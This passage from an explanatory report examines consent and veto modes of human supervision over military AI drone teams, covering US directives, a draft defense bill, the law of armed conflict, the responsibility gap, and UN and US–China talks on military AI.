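The January 2023 version was still current in mid-2026, according to Just Security. By then the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) had ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, so the update was due by 3 September. It could change any of the definitions above.

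The memorandum sets no rule on consent or veto. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A veto meets that definition, but so does the ability to correct the system after it has acted. Its accountability section makes commanders answer for respecting free speech, privacy and other civil liberties when the military uses AI, but does not mention wrong strikes.

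One clause that affects designers requires the government to make sure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially change it without official knowledge and approval. A supplier that discovered a dangerous threshold in a fielded drone could warn the military but could not correct the threshold without approval. After such a warning, the military's commanders and buyers would bear more of the responsibility for leaving the threshold in place.

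The Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defense policy bill, finished on 10 June, is more detailed. According to the Arms Control Association's summary, it would require weapons to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or end an engagement, revert to manual control in a failure, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. Such reports might have provided a count of the false alarms that Patriot crews caught in time, which was missing after the Patriot shootdowns.

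These provisions again set a minimum that a veto mode can meet. The draft refers to enabling commanders and operators "to exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", but a stop button that nobody has time to press might still pass a design check. Whether it passes a realistic test would depend on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

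### What the law asks of operators and commanders

The law of armed conflict applies to people in all three modes. They must distinguish military targets from civilians, refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive for the military gain, and take precautions. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who "plan or decide upon" an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. It also requires the attacking side to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the basic duties.

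An operator who approves a strike in consent mode is plausibly one of the people who decide on it, and so has to verify the target as far as is feasible. In veto mode, the person who decided is more plausibly the commander who activated the system for a certain area and kind of target. The operator's clearest duty in that mode is to cancel the strike when something looks wrong. But operators can't notice a problem in an event they never open, and in the experiments they left more events unopened in veto mode. How much an operator can feasibly verify also depends on time and information, which the operator seldom controls.

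Commanders must give lawful orders, ensure that their subordinates know the law, and prevent or punish violations. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be criminally liable if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. An operator cannot use a plainly illegal order as a defense.

Criminal law generally requires intent or knowledge, at least for the gravest offenses. An operator who carelessly fails to veto a strike has probably not committed a war crime, but the military can still discipline carelessness, as the recommended reprimand in the F/A-18 case shows. The state may owe compensation for an unlawful strike even if no individual is punished.

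### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers and lawyers argue that autonomous weapons leave nobody who can fairly answer for a wrongful death. Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) makes this argument about weapons that choose their own targets. The argument can be adapted to drone teams supervised in veto mode.

Suppose a drone misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier, gives the operator 30 seconds' notice and fires while the operator is checking another drone's target. The operator did not choose the bus and had no time to stop the attack. The commander authorized attacks on troop carriers in that district but never saw this vehicle. The designer delivered a classifier that met its specification and warned that it would sometimes be wrong. Punishing the software would be meaningless. Command responsibility does not obviously make the commander liable, because it requires a crime by a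 subordinate, and a program cannot commit one.

The usual reply is that the commander remains answerable for the decision to use the weapon in that way. Commanders already answer for artillery without knowing where each shell will land, because they know roughly how far shells scatter and can decide whether to fire near a town. The same reasoning works for a veto if the error rates are known. Suppose an agent picks a wrong target in 2% of strikes and the operator stops half of these. Then 1% of strikes go wrong, and over 50 strikes the chance of at least one wrong strike is

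1 − 0.99^50 = 0.39

A commander who permits those 50 strikes can foresee a roughly 40% chance of an incident like the one with the bus, even without foreseeing that one in particular. If the district is full of civilians, the commander's decision to permit the strikes may be reckless.

This reply seems right in principle and narrows the gap considerably. It holds the commander responsible for a decision they took, even if no subordinate committed a crime. But it works only if someone has measured how often operators stop the agent's errors at the pace and with the number of drones the commander ordered. The experiments suggest that this rate varies widely with workload and with how rare the errors are. If no one measured it, the commander can't know what risk they accepted, and much of the blame should move to the officials who fielded the system. A commander who had no other weapon and no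 say in the settings could even become a moral crumple zone in the operator's place.

People who are answerable for a strike do not always have to answer for it, as the Patriot shootdowns showed. A veto makes it more likely that nobody will answer, because the record of a strike may contain no human decision. Consent at least identifies a person who approved the strike, although that proves little if the person had four seconds to look. The Senate draft's records of target selection would be more useful to an investigator if they also showed what was on the operator's screen and for how long.

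### Talks at the United Nations and between Washington and Beijing

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2013, when member states asked for a meeting of experts. A formal group of government experts followed and was still working on a draft text in 2025. In 2023, the UN's New Agenda for Peace set a goal of concluding a binding treaty by 2026. Just Security judged in mid-2026 that the core goals remained unmet, largely because governments disagree about what a lethal autonomous weapon is.

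The disagreement matters for drone teams because it leaves unclear whether a swarm that an operator can only veto counts as autonomous. If a treaty banned weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention, a state could argue that its supervised swarm was exempt because an operator can always press "stop". Under the American definition, the same swarm is autonomous. Negotiators who wanted to rule out a veto that operators can't use effectively would have to specify how much time and information they need. Inspectors would find compliance hard to check, since a software setting can switch a drone from consent to veto mode without any physical change.

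Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. After returning from the talks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

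Bessent's wording allows every mode of supervision. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved" in such decisions and that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions". An operator who approves each strike is involved, as is one who watches a countdown and, arguably, a commander who launched the swarm an hour earlier. Destroying a single truck may not count as a major military action. Bessent also spoke of "SI", for superintelligence, which is the administration's preferred term for advanced AI, and it is unclear whether that includes the image classifier on a small drone.
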